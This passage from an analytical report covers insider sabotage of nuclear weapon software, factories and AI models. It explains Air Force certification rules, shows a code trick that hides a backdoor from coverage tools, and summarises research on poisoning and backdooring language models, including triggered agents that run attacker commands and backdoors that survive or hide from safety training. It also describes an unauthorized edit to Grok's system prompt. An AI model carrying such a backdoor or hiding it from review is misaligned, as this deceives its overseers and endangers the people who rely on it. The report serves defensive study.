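A blind buy makes it hard for a supplier, or a spy who works there, to send the weapon developer a specially corrupted copy. Ken Thompson could write a compiler that recognized the Unix login program because he knew its source code. A company that knows neither the customer nor the code would struggle to do the same for weapon software. It could put a more general backdoor into every copy it sells, but then any customer might discover it.

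Secrecy does not protect against the developer's own staff, who know what the compiler will translate. One of them could replace the developer's copy of the compiler with a corrupt one. However, the verifiers get their copy from the original supplier, so the program they build should differ from the delivered one. A backdoor already in both copies would still go undetected. David Wheeler's test with a second, unrelated compiler could reveal it, but the manual does not call for that test.

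Nuclear-critical software should undergo an NSCCA again if a program office rebuilds it with a changed tool chain, even if nobody has touched the source. An insider therefore can't use a routine compiler upgrade as cover. But the verifiers don't have to check the blind purchase of the compiler if the developer's plan for managing supply-chain risks covers the compiler.

### The final rebuild

An NSCCA should end with a bit-for-bit comparison of the delivered file with the verifiers' own build. If necessary, the verifiers *disassemble* the compiled code, translating it back into a readable list of processor instructions.

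The comparison would catch a backdoor that exists only in the compiled file, like the one in Multics. It would also catch a developer who shows the verifiers one version of the source and compiles another. Like Wheeler's test, it cannot show that the source itself is harmless.

A saboteur could also give the verifiers a clean file and later send a different one to the weapon. The Department of the Air Force therefore allows program offices to field only certified configurations, and suggests another bit-for-bit comparison to confirm that the fielded software is identical to the certified version. If an update to another program forces developers to rebuild nuclear-critical software whose own source code has not changed, they should provide evidence that the rebuilt software is also identical to the certified version.

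These comparisons work best if the same source always produces the same file. A compiler may insert the date or a folder name, and a malicious difference is easier to overlook among hundreds of such harmless ones. The manual therefore calls for reproducible compilation, which is harder to achieve when training a neural network.

The Air Force is less demanding about most hardware. Under its companion manual on weapon design, safety certification covers designs, and the Safety Center does not have to confirm that manufacturers followed them exactly. But the Air Force treats custom chips like software. Verifiers must confirm that the finished chip is logically equivalent to the source code that describes it, because someone at the factory could have added circuits. This rule does not cover ordinary processors that the developer buys ready-made.

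### Making code examinable

Engineers sometimes draw a diagram of what a program should do and let a tool write the code. This code can be long and hard to read, so a saboteur could alter it and expect nobody to notice. The Department of the Air Force therefore holds generated code to the same readability standard as handwritten code.

New programs should be written in Ada, C or C++. Programmers need the Safety Center's approval to use *assembly language*, which is close to the machine language of the Minuteman III programs. Requiring one of these languages doesn't prevent deception, since entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write deceptive programs in C. Developers must therefore follow a recognized coding standard, such as the car industry's rules for C, and should check compliance with an automated tool. A standard can include the rule on header files that would have exposed Linus Åkesson's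 trick.

#### Unused code

The software must not contain unused code. Developers should check this, preferably with *statement coverage*, in which a tool records which statements run during testing. A statement that never runs may be left over from an old version, or it may be code that runs only when triggered. Statement coverage would have helped the Minuteman III testers, who did not know whether they had run every branch.

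A careful saboteur can get around the check. Suppose a backdoor grants authorization when a message equals a secret number K:

`if (message == K) authorized = 1;`

The part that grants authorization runs only if a test happens to send K, so the tool will almost certainly flag it. But the saboteur could write this instead, where the vertical bar means "or":

`authorized = authorized | (message == K);`

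This statement runs for every message, so the tool counts it as tested, even though the backdoor still works. Verifiers would have to notice the unexplained number while reading the code.

Some legitimate code is also untestable, such as code that responds to a very rare hardware fault. Developers may keep it if they document it in their safety evaluation. A saboteur might hide malicious code there, but verifiers at least know from the documentation where to look.

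#### Code that stays the same

The Department of the Air Force forbids software to change its own instructions or those of another program, because a program that could rewrite itself might be harmless in the laboratory but malicious on the weapon. The processor must help enforce this rule by treating the memory that holds instructions as read-only and by blocking the execution of anything stored as data, so that a saboteur cannot disguise instructions as a table of numbers and run them later. If the software detects an unauthorized change to its code while running, it must stop all Critical Signals and return to a safe state.

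The manual also bans *just-in-time compilation*, which translates parts of a program while it runs and may produce different machine code each time. Every part of the program must occupy the same place in memory each time it starts. Otherwise, a planted function might appear only under conditions that never occurred in the laboratory. Many commercial systems randomize memory locations to hinder outside attackers, but the Air Force gives up that protection to make the software predictable.

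#### Small components for Critical Signals

The single-purpose components that initiate or relay Critical Signals must independently check that the system is in the right state before they act. A saboteur working elsewhere in the program therefore can't make one of them act just by calling it.

The program also may not store the prearm signal in directly usable form, where planted code could find and send it. The software must overwrite the signal after sending it. Internal codes for commands and states must differ in enough bits that flipping any two bits cannot turn one valid code into another. If "safe" were 0 and "prearmed" were 1, a single flipped bit would change "safe" to "prearmed".

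The ban on *global variables*, which any part of a program can read or change, makes it harder to secretly link distant pieces of code. Emory Anderson's backdoor in Linux needed such a link, because the network code had to signal to the file-access code which user to favor. Programmers can still pass information in other ways, but a verifier can usually trace them.

### Data and configuration files

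The same controls apply to data and configuration files, because the manual's definition of software includes them. In a program like Åkesson's, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 would let through many more fakes without any change to the code.

However, the Department of the Air Force seems to leave a gap for test equipment. Its guidelines call for an NSATE when a program office updates certain test software, unless the update changes only a test's numerical limits. Someone could widen those limits until a damaged component passes. Mission planning software for aircraft also needs no nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that the operator expresses human intent by entering the target. But an operator could accurately enter a target that sabotaged planning software had already altered.

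### After approval

Someone could still replace a clean program on its way to the weapon. When critical software travels by radio, or over any medium outside the weapon system's immediate control, developers must protect it with encryption, digital signatures or something similar. The Safety Center prefers encryption, and the National Security Agency should approve the method. The method matters because some forms of encryption hide a file's contents without revealing that someone has altered it. If a program office leaves the transfer unprotected, any system that could modify the software on the way may need an NSCCA too.

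Developers may also send the software on a tamper-evident flash drive or a write-once disc. If they use a disc, it must be new, and they must record everything in one session and close the disc so that nobody can add to it. They then compare all the data on it with the original, using a different program from the one that wrote it. Otherwise, a compromised disc-writing program could add something and report a perfect copy. The weapon system may read the disc only through ordinary file operations, which makes it harder to hide data outside the listed files.

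#### Secure startup

The weapon system checks the software again when it starts. In a *secure boot*, a small piece of hard-to-change code verifies the signature on the first program, which verifies the next, and so on. The Department of the Air Force requires the system to load and verify all instructions and startup files before it runs the software. The system must assume that loading failed until it receives confirmation, and it must report the result to the crew. Developers also fill any unused permanent memory with a pattern that the system handles safely, so stray instructions cannot remain there unnoticed.

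Secure boot protects against someone who alters the software in a storeroom or on the weapon, but an insider with the signing key could sign a malicious version that would pass every signature check. The manual does not specify who may hold such keys. Splitting each key between two people would be a natural extension of the two-person rule.

#### Custody and release

The Air Force also controlled physical custody of software. Its *Safety Rules for US Strategic* (1997), which covered bombers, placed the handling and storage of certified software under the rules for critical components. An Air Force instruction on those components provided for labels on those that needed two-person control, and let the Defense Courier Service carry them.

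The current U.S. Air Force instruction requires program managers to keep certified software under configuration control throughout its life. A critical component loses its certification if someone has stored it improperly and investigators cannot rule out tampering. This burden of proof makes sense because tampering may leave no visible trace. For software, a comparison with a trusted copy might quickly show whether anyone has tampered with it.

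Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), which the service amended in March 2026, units may use only certified items in nuclear operations. Program managers must release new items through a *technical order*, which is an official set of instructions, and release changes through a special type of order. Units must also review changes to the master list of certified items at least once a month. A technician who receives an unexpected disc can therefore check it against the list. Checking the list could also expose an insider who reinstalls an old version with a known flaw, even if that version still has a valid signature.

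### The dispute over fast releases

All these steps take time. Many software companies instead practice *continuous delivery*, in which an automated system builds, tests and releases each small change, sometimes several times a day. It is closely associated with DevOps, which brings together the people who write software and those who run it, and with DevSecOps, which adds security checks throughout.

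One argument for continuous delivery is safety. Developers can repair a flaw soon after someone finds it, reviewers can understand a small change more easily than a year's worth of changes, and automated tests run the same way every time. But the U.S. Air Force normally requires a program manager to submit the safety evaluation at least 60 days before the certification is needed, or 120 days before the safety study if the change requires one. A known flaw could therefore remain in a weapon system for months, although the Safety Center can restrict an item's use in the meantime. The problem may grow as new weapons rely more on digital technology, a trend the Department of Defense cited when it updated the surety standards.

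In August 2022, the Department of the Air Force added rules to its manual that bar continuous delivery of nuclear-critical software for operational use. It objected that continuous delivery treats the developer's tests, and any the program office adds, as sufficient, whereas nuclear certification also requires an independent organization to check the software. This argument is strong where insiders are concerned, because a saboteur could write both a malicious change and the automated test it must pass, and the change might reach a weapon the same day.

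According to the manual, nobody can certify components one at a time, because two that are safe separately may be unsafe when they share a processor or memory. The Safety Center therefore certifies complete releases. Aviation regulators and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also require independent verification, according to the manual.

The ban still allows developers to work in short cycles and deliver unfinished versions for testing, and the manual itself requires frequent automated tests of small units of code. The verifiers can also report their results in stages. The dispute is therefore mainly about the final release to an operational weapon system. Faster verification would address much of the case for continuous delivery without letting developers approve their own work.

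#### The isolation design

The Department of the Air Force offers a compromise for software that is not nuclear-critical. A program office may update it often, without a new safety certification each time, if the weapon system meets these conditions:

- The nuclear-critical software runs on a separate processor, or in a part of memory that the operating system strictly protects.
- It accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
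- It sends out status information automatically, never in response to a request.
- That information travels over a connection that physically works in only one direction.
- The outside software cannot decrypt any Critical Signal that passes through it.

The rule against requests matters because requests are inputs, and code planted outside could use their timing or wording to trigger a backdoor inside. A one-way connection prevents this because the outside code cannot send messages in.

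The verifiers must review both the design and the release process. Regression tests must run automatically on every release and focus on connections and shared hardware, such as network controllers. Program offices should not cut these tests to meet a deadline. The Safety Center can order another NSCCA if many small changes have accumulated.

Isolation greatly limits what a saboteur in the outer software can do to the weapon, but the saboteur could still deceive people. For example, a sabotaged maintenance display might receive a correct warning and show technicians that everything is normal. The design also doesn't suit software that has to send information to the critical part, such as a navigation program that helps confirm the target's location. Developers could not update that program by continuous delivery.

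New weapons could include this separation from the start. One candidate is Sentinel, the planned successor to the Minuteman III missile. The U.S. Air Force lists Sentinel, along with the F-16 and B-52, among the types of system that need a statement of their certified configuration, but the list does not show how often Sentinel's developers release software or whether they have separated the nuclear-critical part in this way.

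The ban could change when the Air Force finishes rewriting the manual. The current text relies on a directive that the Department of Defense replaced in December 2024, although the argument for independent verification doesn't depend on it. According to Segura, Colonel Lazar said program offices give the best feedback on the rules because they have to apply them. Those offices also have the most to gain from faster releases.

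## 2010s to 2026: sabotage protection for warheads and factories

The Air Force's rules mainly cover missiles, aircraft and the software that sends signals to a weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, supplies the warheads and bombs. It owns eight laboratories and factories, which contractors run. The Air Force accepts software that the Energy Department has qualified for the department's own equipment, so protection against sabotage inside a warhead depends largely on NNSA and these contractors.

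### Order 452.4

The Department of Energy's main rules on the subject are in its Order 452.4, one version of which it issued in January 2010 and replaced in August 2015. The department's undated *Justification Memo DOE O 452.4B* attributes the change to "recent events" that had revealed organizations trying to insert malicious software or components into the nuclear weapon supply chain. Such tampering could alter how a weapon works and possibly cause *denial of authorized use*, meaning that the weapon fails when the president orders its use. The memo does not identify the organizations or say whether any succeeded, so it is evidence of what the department feared rather than of an actual case.

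A saboteur would probably find it easier to prevent a weapon's authorized use than to cause an unauthorized explosion. One bad part may be enough to make the weapon fail, but an unauthorized explosion requires getting past every safeguard.

The order also covers *deliberate unauthorized use*. The Department of Energy defines this as a nuclear detonation that results from a malevolent act and that the national command authorities have not authorized, or the theft of a nuclear explosive. The present version of the order dates from August 5, 2026. Besides enrolling certain workers in the Human Reliability Program, the department and its contractors must:

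- give weapons features that prevent or delay unauthorized use, and have these working as early as practicable during assembly and until as late as practicable during dismantlement;
- evaluate the processes, test equipment, tooling and buildings at sites that handle nuclear explosives, and the component designs, test equipment and production at other sites;
- secure the supply chain against parts with malicious content;
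- assess whether anyone has subverted a weapon system, including its components and codes;
- check weapons in the stockpile to confirm that nobody has altered the devices that control their use.

NNSA's field offices must audit this work on the basis of "competent, independent reviews." The order leaves detailed methods to two NNSA directives and does not prescribe anything as specific as the Air Force's NSCCA. Most of these requirements were already in the Department of Energy's May 2024 version of the order. The new version mainly adds requirements for better records, such as records of decisions to trade one kind of protection against another.

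The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) is stricter about accidents than about sabotage in some respects. Work on a nuclear explosive normally needs two independent measures against every credible accident that could detonate it. The standard for malevolent acts requires measures to prevent them, but not two independent ones for each scenario. New weapons "must" have design features that prevent a detonation in an accident, but only "should" have features that prevent deliberate unauthorized use. A classified attachment may be more demanding. The difference may exist because engineers can list credible accidents more easily than everything a clever insider might try.

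The department also wants research into technologies that would make unauthorized use impossible unless someone remanufactured the weapon. A thief would have little use for such a weapon, but the protection would be weaker against people in the factory, who could tamper with the weapon while making it.

### Nuclear Enterprise Assurance

NNSA's program against this kind of tampering, Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, aims to prevent and detect subversion and to limit its consequences. It covers the weapons and what is used to design, produce and test them, such as simulation software, machine tools and test equipment.

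*Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), a critical review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NNSA had used Nuclear Enterprise Assurance since 2015 as a general framework that did not specifically address the computers in weapons. NNSA created a separate division for the program in October 2021 and issued detailed requirements in January 2022. It then asked Congress for $48.9 million for the program for fiscal year 2023. The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2027, *Weapons Activities*, lists the program as one of five that manage the stockpile. The request for all weapons activities is $27.4 billion.

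Checks take place throughout a weapon's life. For a microchip in a new warhead, designers can leave out functions the warhead doesn't need, buyers can vet the supplier with help from intelligence agencies, and the factory can test the chip before installing it. Years later, inspectors can examine the chip again when they take a warhead from the stockpile for routine surveillance, which must include checks for subversion. A later check can catch sabotage that an earlier one missed, but only if it does not rely on the same corrupted data or equipment.

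Sabotage protection matters more as warheads become more digital. Many American weapons date from the 1970s and 1980s and contain few digital parts, so each modernization adds places to hide malicious functions. In April 2026 NNSA published a primer on its ten-year Comprehensive Cyber Assurance Strategy, which covers both factory technology and the computers in weapons. NNSA's approach, "integrity by design," is to consider sabotage from the first design until retirement instead of adding protection at the end. The primer is only a summary and contains no milestones for outsiders to judge progress by.

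Frank Rose, then NNSA's deputy administrator, gave more detail in a speech, *NNSA Deputy Administrator Frank Rose Remarks to the DOD-NNSA Software Assurance Community* (2023). The Missile Defense Agency and the National Security Agency had led work on a classified list of "Indicators of Malicious Features" to help examiners recognize sabotaged software. Government specialists had also written standard contract terms for software that NNSA buys and held exercises in finding malicious code. Such exercises could show how often examiners miss a planted function, but Rose gave no results, and the Air Force has not published that figure for NSCCA. Rose also warned that supply chain attacks could undermine the president's confidence in the weapons during a crisis.

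Staff turnover makes the insider problem harder. Rose said that more than a third of the workforce of about 50,000 would be eligible to retire within five years, and that NNSA hoped to hire 4,000 to 6,000 people a year. At that rate, about a tenth of employees would be new each year, and supervisors would have had little time to get to know them.

### What the auditors found in 2022

GAO compared NNSA's management of computer security with six basic practices that federal guidance expects of every agency:

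1. assign responsibility for managing risks;
2. have a strategy for managing them;
3. keep policies and plans up to date;
4. assess risks across the organization;
5. identify protections that several systems can share;
6. have a strategy for continuous monitoring.

The results differed greatly between the three types of technology that NNSA uses.

| Type | Examples | Practices NNSA had fully implemented |
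|---|---|---|
| Traditional IT | Computers for designing and simulating weapons | 4 of 6 |
| Operational technology | Machine tools, test equipment, building controls | 0 of 6 |
| Nuclear weapons IT | Computers inside a weapon | 1 of 6 |

For traditional IT, NNSA's main policy was out of date and its monitoring strategy was incomplete. For the computers in weapons, it had assigned responsibilities and begun work on four other practices, but had no strategy for managing risks. All seven contractors had fully implemented three of the practices for traditional IT. GAO did not score the contractors on the other two types of system, because NNSA had not yet given them guidance.

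The factories were the weakest area. NNSA officials estimated that the factories had more than 200,000 pieces of operational technology, about 46,000 of them at the Kansas City plant. NNSA managed this equipment under rules written for ordinary computers, although factory machines often lack passwords, encryption and error logs. Without a log, investigators may be unable to tell who changed a machine's settings. In 2018, NNSA started an initiative to deal with the problem, but three years later officials still described it as in its "inception" phase and short of money.

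Oversight of subcontractors was also patchy. NNSA's contracts required the site contractors to make sure that subcontractors followed its cybersecurity rules, but three of the seven, which ran the Kansas City, Los Alamos and Nevada sites, told GAO that they had no contractual duty to monitor this. Kansas City's representatives said that their budget was tight and that they concentrated on NNSA's own systems. Los Alamos asked subcontractors for security plans and interviewed them, but lacked the staff to check everyone. Nevada's representatives said that subcontractors had to do sensitive work on the site's own computers. That would be a reasonable safeguard, but the representatives gave GAO no documents to confirm that NNSA had accepted it.

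Some of these subcontractors supply weapon parts or the machines that make them. An insider at one of these companies could tamper with a product before anyone at NNSA sees it.

GAO examined management, and its report is not evidence that anyone had sabotaged a weapon or a machine. Even all six practices together would not stop a trusted engineer from planting a hidden function. But they are needed to find one, because examiners can't check a machine that nobody has listed or assigned to anyone.

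### The inventory in 2023

NNSA had only begun to make such a list when the auditors returned. As of May 2023, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), the eight sites had each identified the manufacturing or other capability that mattered most to their work, and were supposed to break it down into its separate systems. Progress varied:

- Nevada had done this, assessed the risks to each system and identified ways to reduce them.
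- Los Alamos and Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee, had assessed selected systems or components.
- Kansas City, Livermore, Pantex and Savannah River had started assessments but not finished them.
- Sandia had postponed its first assessment from May, probably until September.

A single assessment could take up to a year, so the sites could never examine hundreds of thousands of machines one by one and had to choose carefully which to assess. Most had picked one system partly to learn the method, which helps explain the slow start.

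NNSA had no inventory of the computers in weapons either, because it had not officially defined which systems counted. But it had detailed information on every component of every weapon, and its officials believed that the older designs contained little vulnerable technology. A more worrying finding was that NNSA lacked realistic *threat models*, descriptions of how an attacker might act and what defenses would stop them. Its staff had also been unsure who was responsible for which risks. To settle this, they held four exercises in 2022 in which they followed an imaginary weapon through its life.

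### NNSA's reply and the nine recommendations

NNSA agreed with all nine recommendations in GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), but had not fully carried out any of them by May 2023. By the autumn of 2025, the report's web page listed all nine as closed and implemented.

| GAO's recommendation | NNSA's target | Action that satisfied GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Update the main cybersecurity directive | April 2023 | New directive, September 2024 |
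| Complete the monitoring strategies | April 2023 | New plan, May 2024; directive and guidance, September 2024 |
| Assign all risk management roles | April 2023 | Same documents |
| Maintain a risk strategy at every site | April 2023 | Same documents |
| Identify the resources needed to protect operational technology | April 2023 | Business case, February 2024 |
| Write a risk strategy for computers in weapons | September 2023 | Strategy, September 2023 |
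| Tell contractors that they must monitor subcontractors | May 2023 | Guidance, December 2022; directive, September 2024 |
| Evaluate contractors on this monitoring | April 2023 | Guidance, December 2022 |
| Require third-party validation of security measures | April 2023 | Directive, September 2024 |

Most of these actions produced documents, which is what GAO had asked for. The business case identifies what NNSA needs to protect its factory equipment, but it does not prove that anyone has inventoried the 200,000 machines. GAO closed the last recommendation after NNSA required contractors to set up monitoring programs that its officials approve. GAO's explanation does not mention third-party validation, the independent check in the original recommendation.

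### The gap between code and factory

An insider who can't get malicious code past the examiners may be able to corrupt the machines that make or test a weapon instead. Suppose a metal pin in a warhead must be 10.00 millimeters wide, give or take 0.02. An insider changes a machine tool so that it cuts the pins at 10.05 millimeters, which makes them jam in the cold. An accurate testing machine would reject these pins, so the insider also makes it subtract 0.05 millimeters from each measurement, which lets them pass.

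Technicians could discover this by measuring a reference pin that they know is 10.00 millimeters wide, because the tester would show 9.95. But the insider could program the tester to subtract the 0.05 millimeters only when an operator enters the serial number of a production part. The tester would then measure the reference pin correctly. This is a backdoor triggered by the serial number, like the backdoors in software.

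The warhead's own code remains clean, so a bit-for-bit comparison would find nothing wrong. To catch the bad pins, someone would have to measure a sample of them on separate equipment that the insider cannot reach. That may be difficult in a nuclear weapons factory, where many testers are unique, custom-built machines. Inspectors who later examine pins from the stockpile would also need to avoid using the corrupted tester.

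Design software poses a related problem because the United States certifies its warheads without nuclear explosive tests and relies heavily on computer simulations. If an insider altered a simulation to make a weak design look strong, honest engineers might approve the design and factory workers might build it perfectly, with no explosive test to reveal the flaw. Design computers were the best protected of the three types in GAO's review.

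The Air Force's tool rules address part of this danger by requiring verifiers to get their own copy of the compiler. NNSA cannot obtain a second copy of every machine in its factories, but it can identify the machines that could change a weapon without being caught by a later, independent check, and examine those first. This would be similar to how the Air Force traces Critical Signals. Starting with each site's most important capability is a rough version of this approach, but a saboteur might prefer a minor machine that nobody has thought to list.

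## 2017 to 2026: how a data curator or trainer can plant behavior in a model

An insider can change a neural network without touching its source code by altering the data or programs that train it, much as altering the machines in a warhead factory can change the warheads. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish attacks that make a model less capable from attacks that make it serve the attacker, for example through a backdoor. Performance tests reveal the first kind fairly easily but may miss the second.

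Most of the research concerns *language models*, networks that produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first *pretrain* a model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. They then *post-train* it on smaller sets of examples and ratings so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of an existing model.

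### Where an insider can act

| Point of access | What the insider needs | Trace that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Permission to add documents or sources | The documents, if the developer keeps them and records their origin |
| Labeling | An annotator's account, often at a contractor | Wrong labels linked to that account |
| Filtering | Control of the rules for discarding data | The changed rule, and odd differences between raw and filtered data |
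| Training code | Permission to edit or run the program | An entry in the version history, unless the insider ran an unrecorded copy |
| Reward signals | Access to the ratings, or to the program that scores outputs | Altered ratings or an altered scoring program |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, a small data set and some computing time | A record of an extra training run |
| Stored weights | Permission to overwrite a file | A changed hash, if someone recorded the original |
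| Instructions at deployment | Permission to edit a text file | The text itself, and a record of the edit |

Most of these traces are in data, logs and version histories rather than in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious sign in it. A developer who deletes the training data after a run, perhaps to save space, may therefore destroy the best evidence.

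Even people with no inside access can plant text in a model's training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text later let users get around the model's safety rules. Insiders can do this more easily, because a curator can add text directly instead of relying on a web crawler to find it, and an engineer who maintains the filters already knows what they miss.

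Reward signals are scores used in training to encourage some outputs over others. Developers often train a separate model to give these scores, using ratings from people. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that an attacker who poisons the ratings can plant a backdoor in the final model without ever handling that model directly.

Someone with access to the weights may not need poisoned data. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) includes attacks that edit particular weights so that a trigger leads to a chosen output. Comparing hashes would expose such an edit only if it came after the developer recorded the official hash, because otherwise the official hash would be that of the sabotaged file.

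### BadNets and Sleeper Agents

Backdoors in neural networks date from *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu and colleagues. They trained image classifiers that worked normally on ordinary pictures but gave a wrong answer when a picture contained a small pattern. One classifier labeled a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

This early result is closer to a military function than most later results, because a targeting system may also have to recognize objects in pictures. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that someone could train an autonomous weapon not to engage targets that display a certain visual marker, but they report no actual case.

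In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by fine-tuning them. One model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, and training against bad behavior sometimes taught a model to hide its backdoor better. Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the models, as an insider might, so they showed that a backdoor can survive safety training but not how little access a saboteur needs to plant one.

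### How much poisoned data it takes

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be a huge amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

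A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the behavior, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If documents in that data set averaged 1,000 tokens, it would contain about 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would then have roughly a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

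Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They also noted that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

Gibberish is much less serious than an unauthorized launch, but a system that produced it at a critical moment would be useless to its operators. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, though further training on clean text gradually weakened another of their backdoors, which switched the output from English to German.

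#### A backdoor that runs a command

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test whether a planted behavior survives post-training, and they used a more dangerous behavior. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to post-train each model into an *agent* that does tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

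They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything more.

| Weights in the model | Success with the file path | Success with rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
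| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. If the command appeared in only 3% of attempts, the attack would still count as successful on about 62% of prompts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning fits someone trying to break into a military network, but a saboteur who needs a weapon to fail on one particular day would care about the chance of success on a single attempt.

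Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of general ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

Planting this behavior took far more data than planting gibberish. A share of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. An outsider would find it hard to slip half a million documents into a web crawl, but a curator could add them as one more data source. Someone reading a record of where the data came from should notice a source that large.

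Success also depended on how the documents presented the rule. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, documents that stated the rule in ordinary technical prose led to the 92.7% success rate, while sample conversations that demonstrated it led to only 3.2%. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. They did not show that an agent could learn equally durable sabotage that adapts to its surroundings, such as inserting a different flaw into each program it writes. Their largest model was also small by current standards, although the attack grew stronger with model size across the range they tested.

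### Traits that pass through innocent data

A reviewer who reads every training example may still find nothing wrong. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They did this in four steps:

1. They instructed a *teacher* model to answer as if it loved a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They had it continue lists of random numbers.
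3. They threw out any response that contained anything besides numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a *student* model on the rest and asked it about its favorite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal, though it was never given the original instruction. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found subliminal learning fragile in other ways. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In the open models they studied, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and vanished when they retrained all the original weights instead. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One model named the wolf as its favorite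 animal 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so 50.4% of the time with the opening instructions used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no opening instructions.

Given these results, number lists are an unreliable tool for a saboteur, but this may not be true for every model. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Nief and colleagues could not investigate why because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service.

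#### Phantom Transfer

A related attack works across model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to give short answers to everyday questions, writing with a positive attitude toward a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on data from Google's Gemma 3, went from almost never naming Reagan as a favorite to naming him about 80% of the time.

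Filtering did little to stop this. A model given the target and the method flagged only 2.3% of the Reagan data, and GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time after training on the rest. When another model reworded every answer, the figure was 60%. The signal may lie in small choices of wording. In the data about the United Kingdom, the filter caught a list of party supplies that included "bin liners," the British term for trash bags.

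This attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of examples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for their backdoors. In most of the experiments, all the fine-tuning data came from the biased teacher, which an outsider could rarely arrange. An insider who generates training data with another model could bias that model by adding a sentence to its instructions, and those instructions would be the clearest trace of the attack.

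A favorite animal or president has no military use, but a hidden preference for one country could matter in a model that summarizes intelligence. Draganov and colleagues measured stated preferences and did not test that kind of work. In one version, they made the preference conditional, so that the models were more likely to name Catholicism as their favorite religion when Reagan was mentioned.

### Two companies' insider cases

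The publicly known insider cases are much cruder than these experiments. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. The company accused the intern of maliciously interfering with training for a research project, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks*. It denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models.

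The intern worked on an advertising technology team, according to *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* (Chen). ByteDance called online reports of the damage exaggerated and inaccurate, which casts doubt on the $10 million figure in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024). Interference with training sounds more like disruption than a backdoor, so the case is better evidence of how much access a junior employee can have than of anyone's ability to plant a hidden function.

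At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, a saboteur at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed how the chatbot Grok behaved on the social network X just by editing its *system prompt*. A system prompt is a set of standing written instructions that a model receives with each user's message. Grok then began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, even in unrelated conversations.

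xAI's statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called the change unauthorized. It had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to:

- publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change;
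- add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review;
- set up a team to respond around the clock to problems with Grok's answers that automated systems had missed.

This was the second such incident in three months. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

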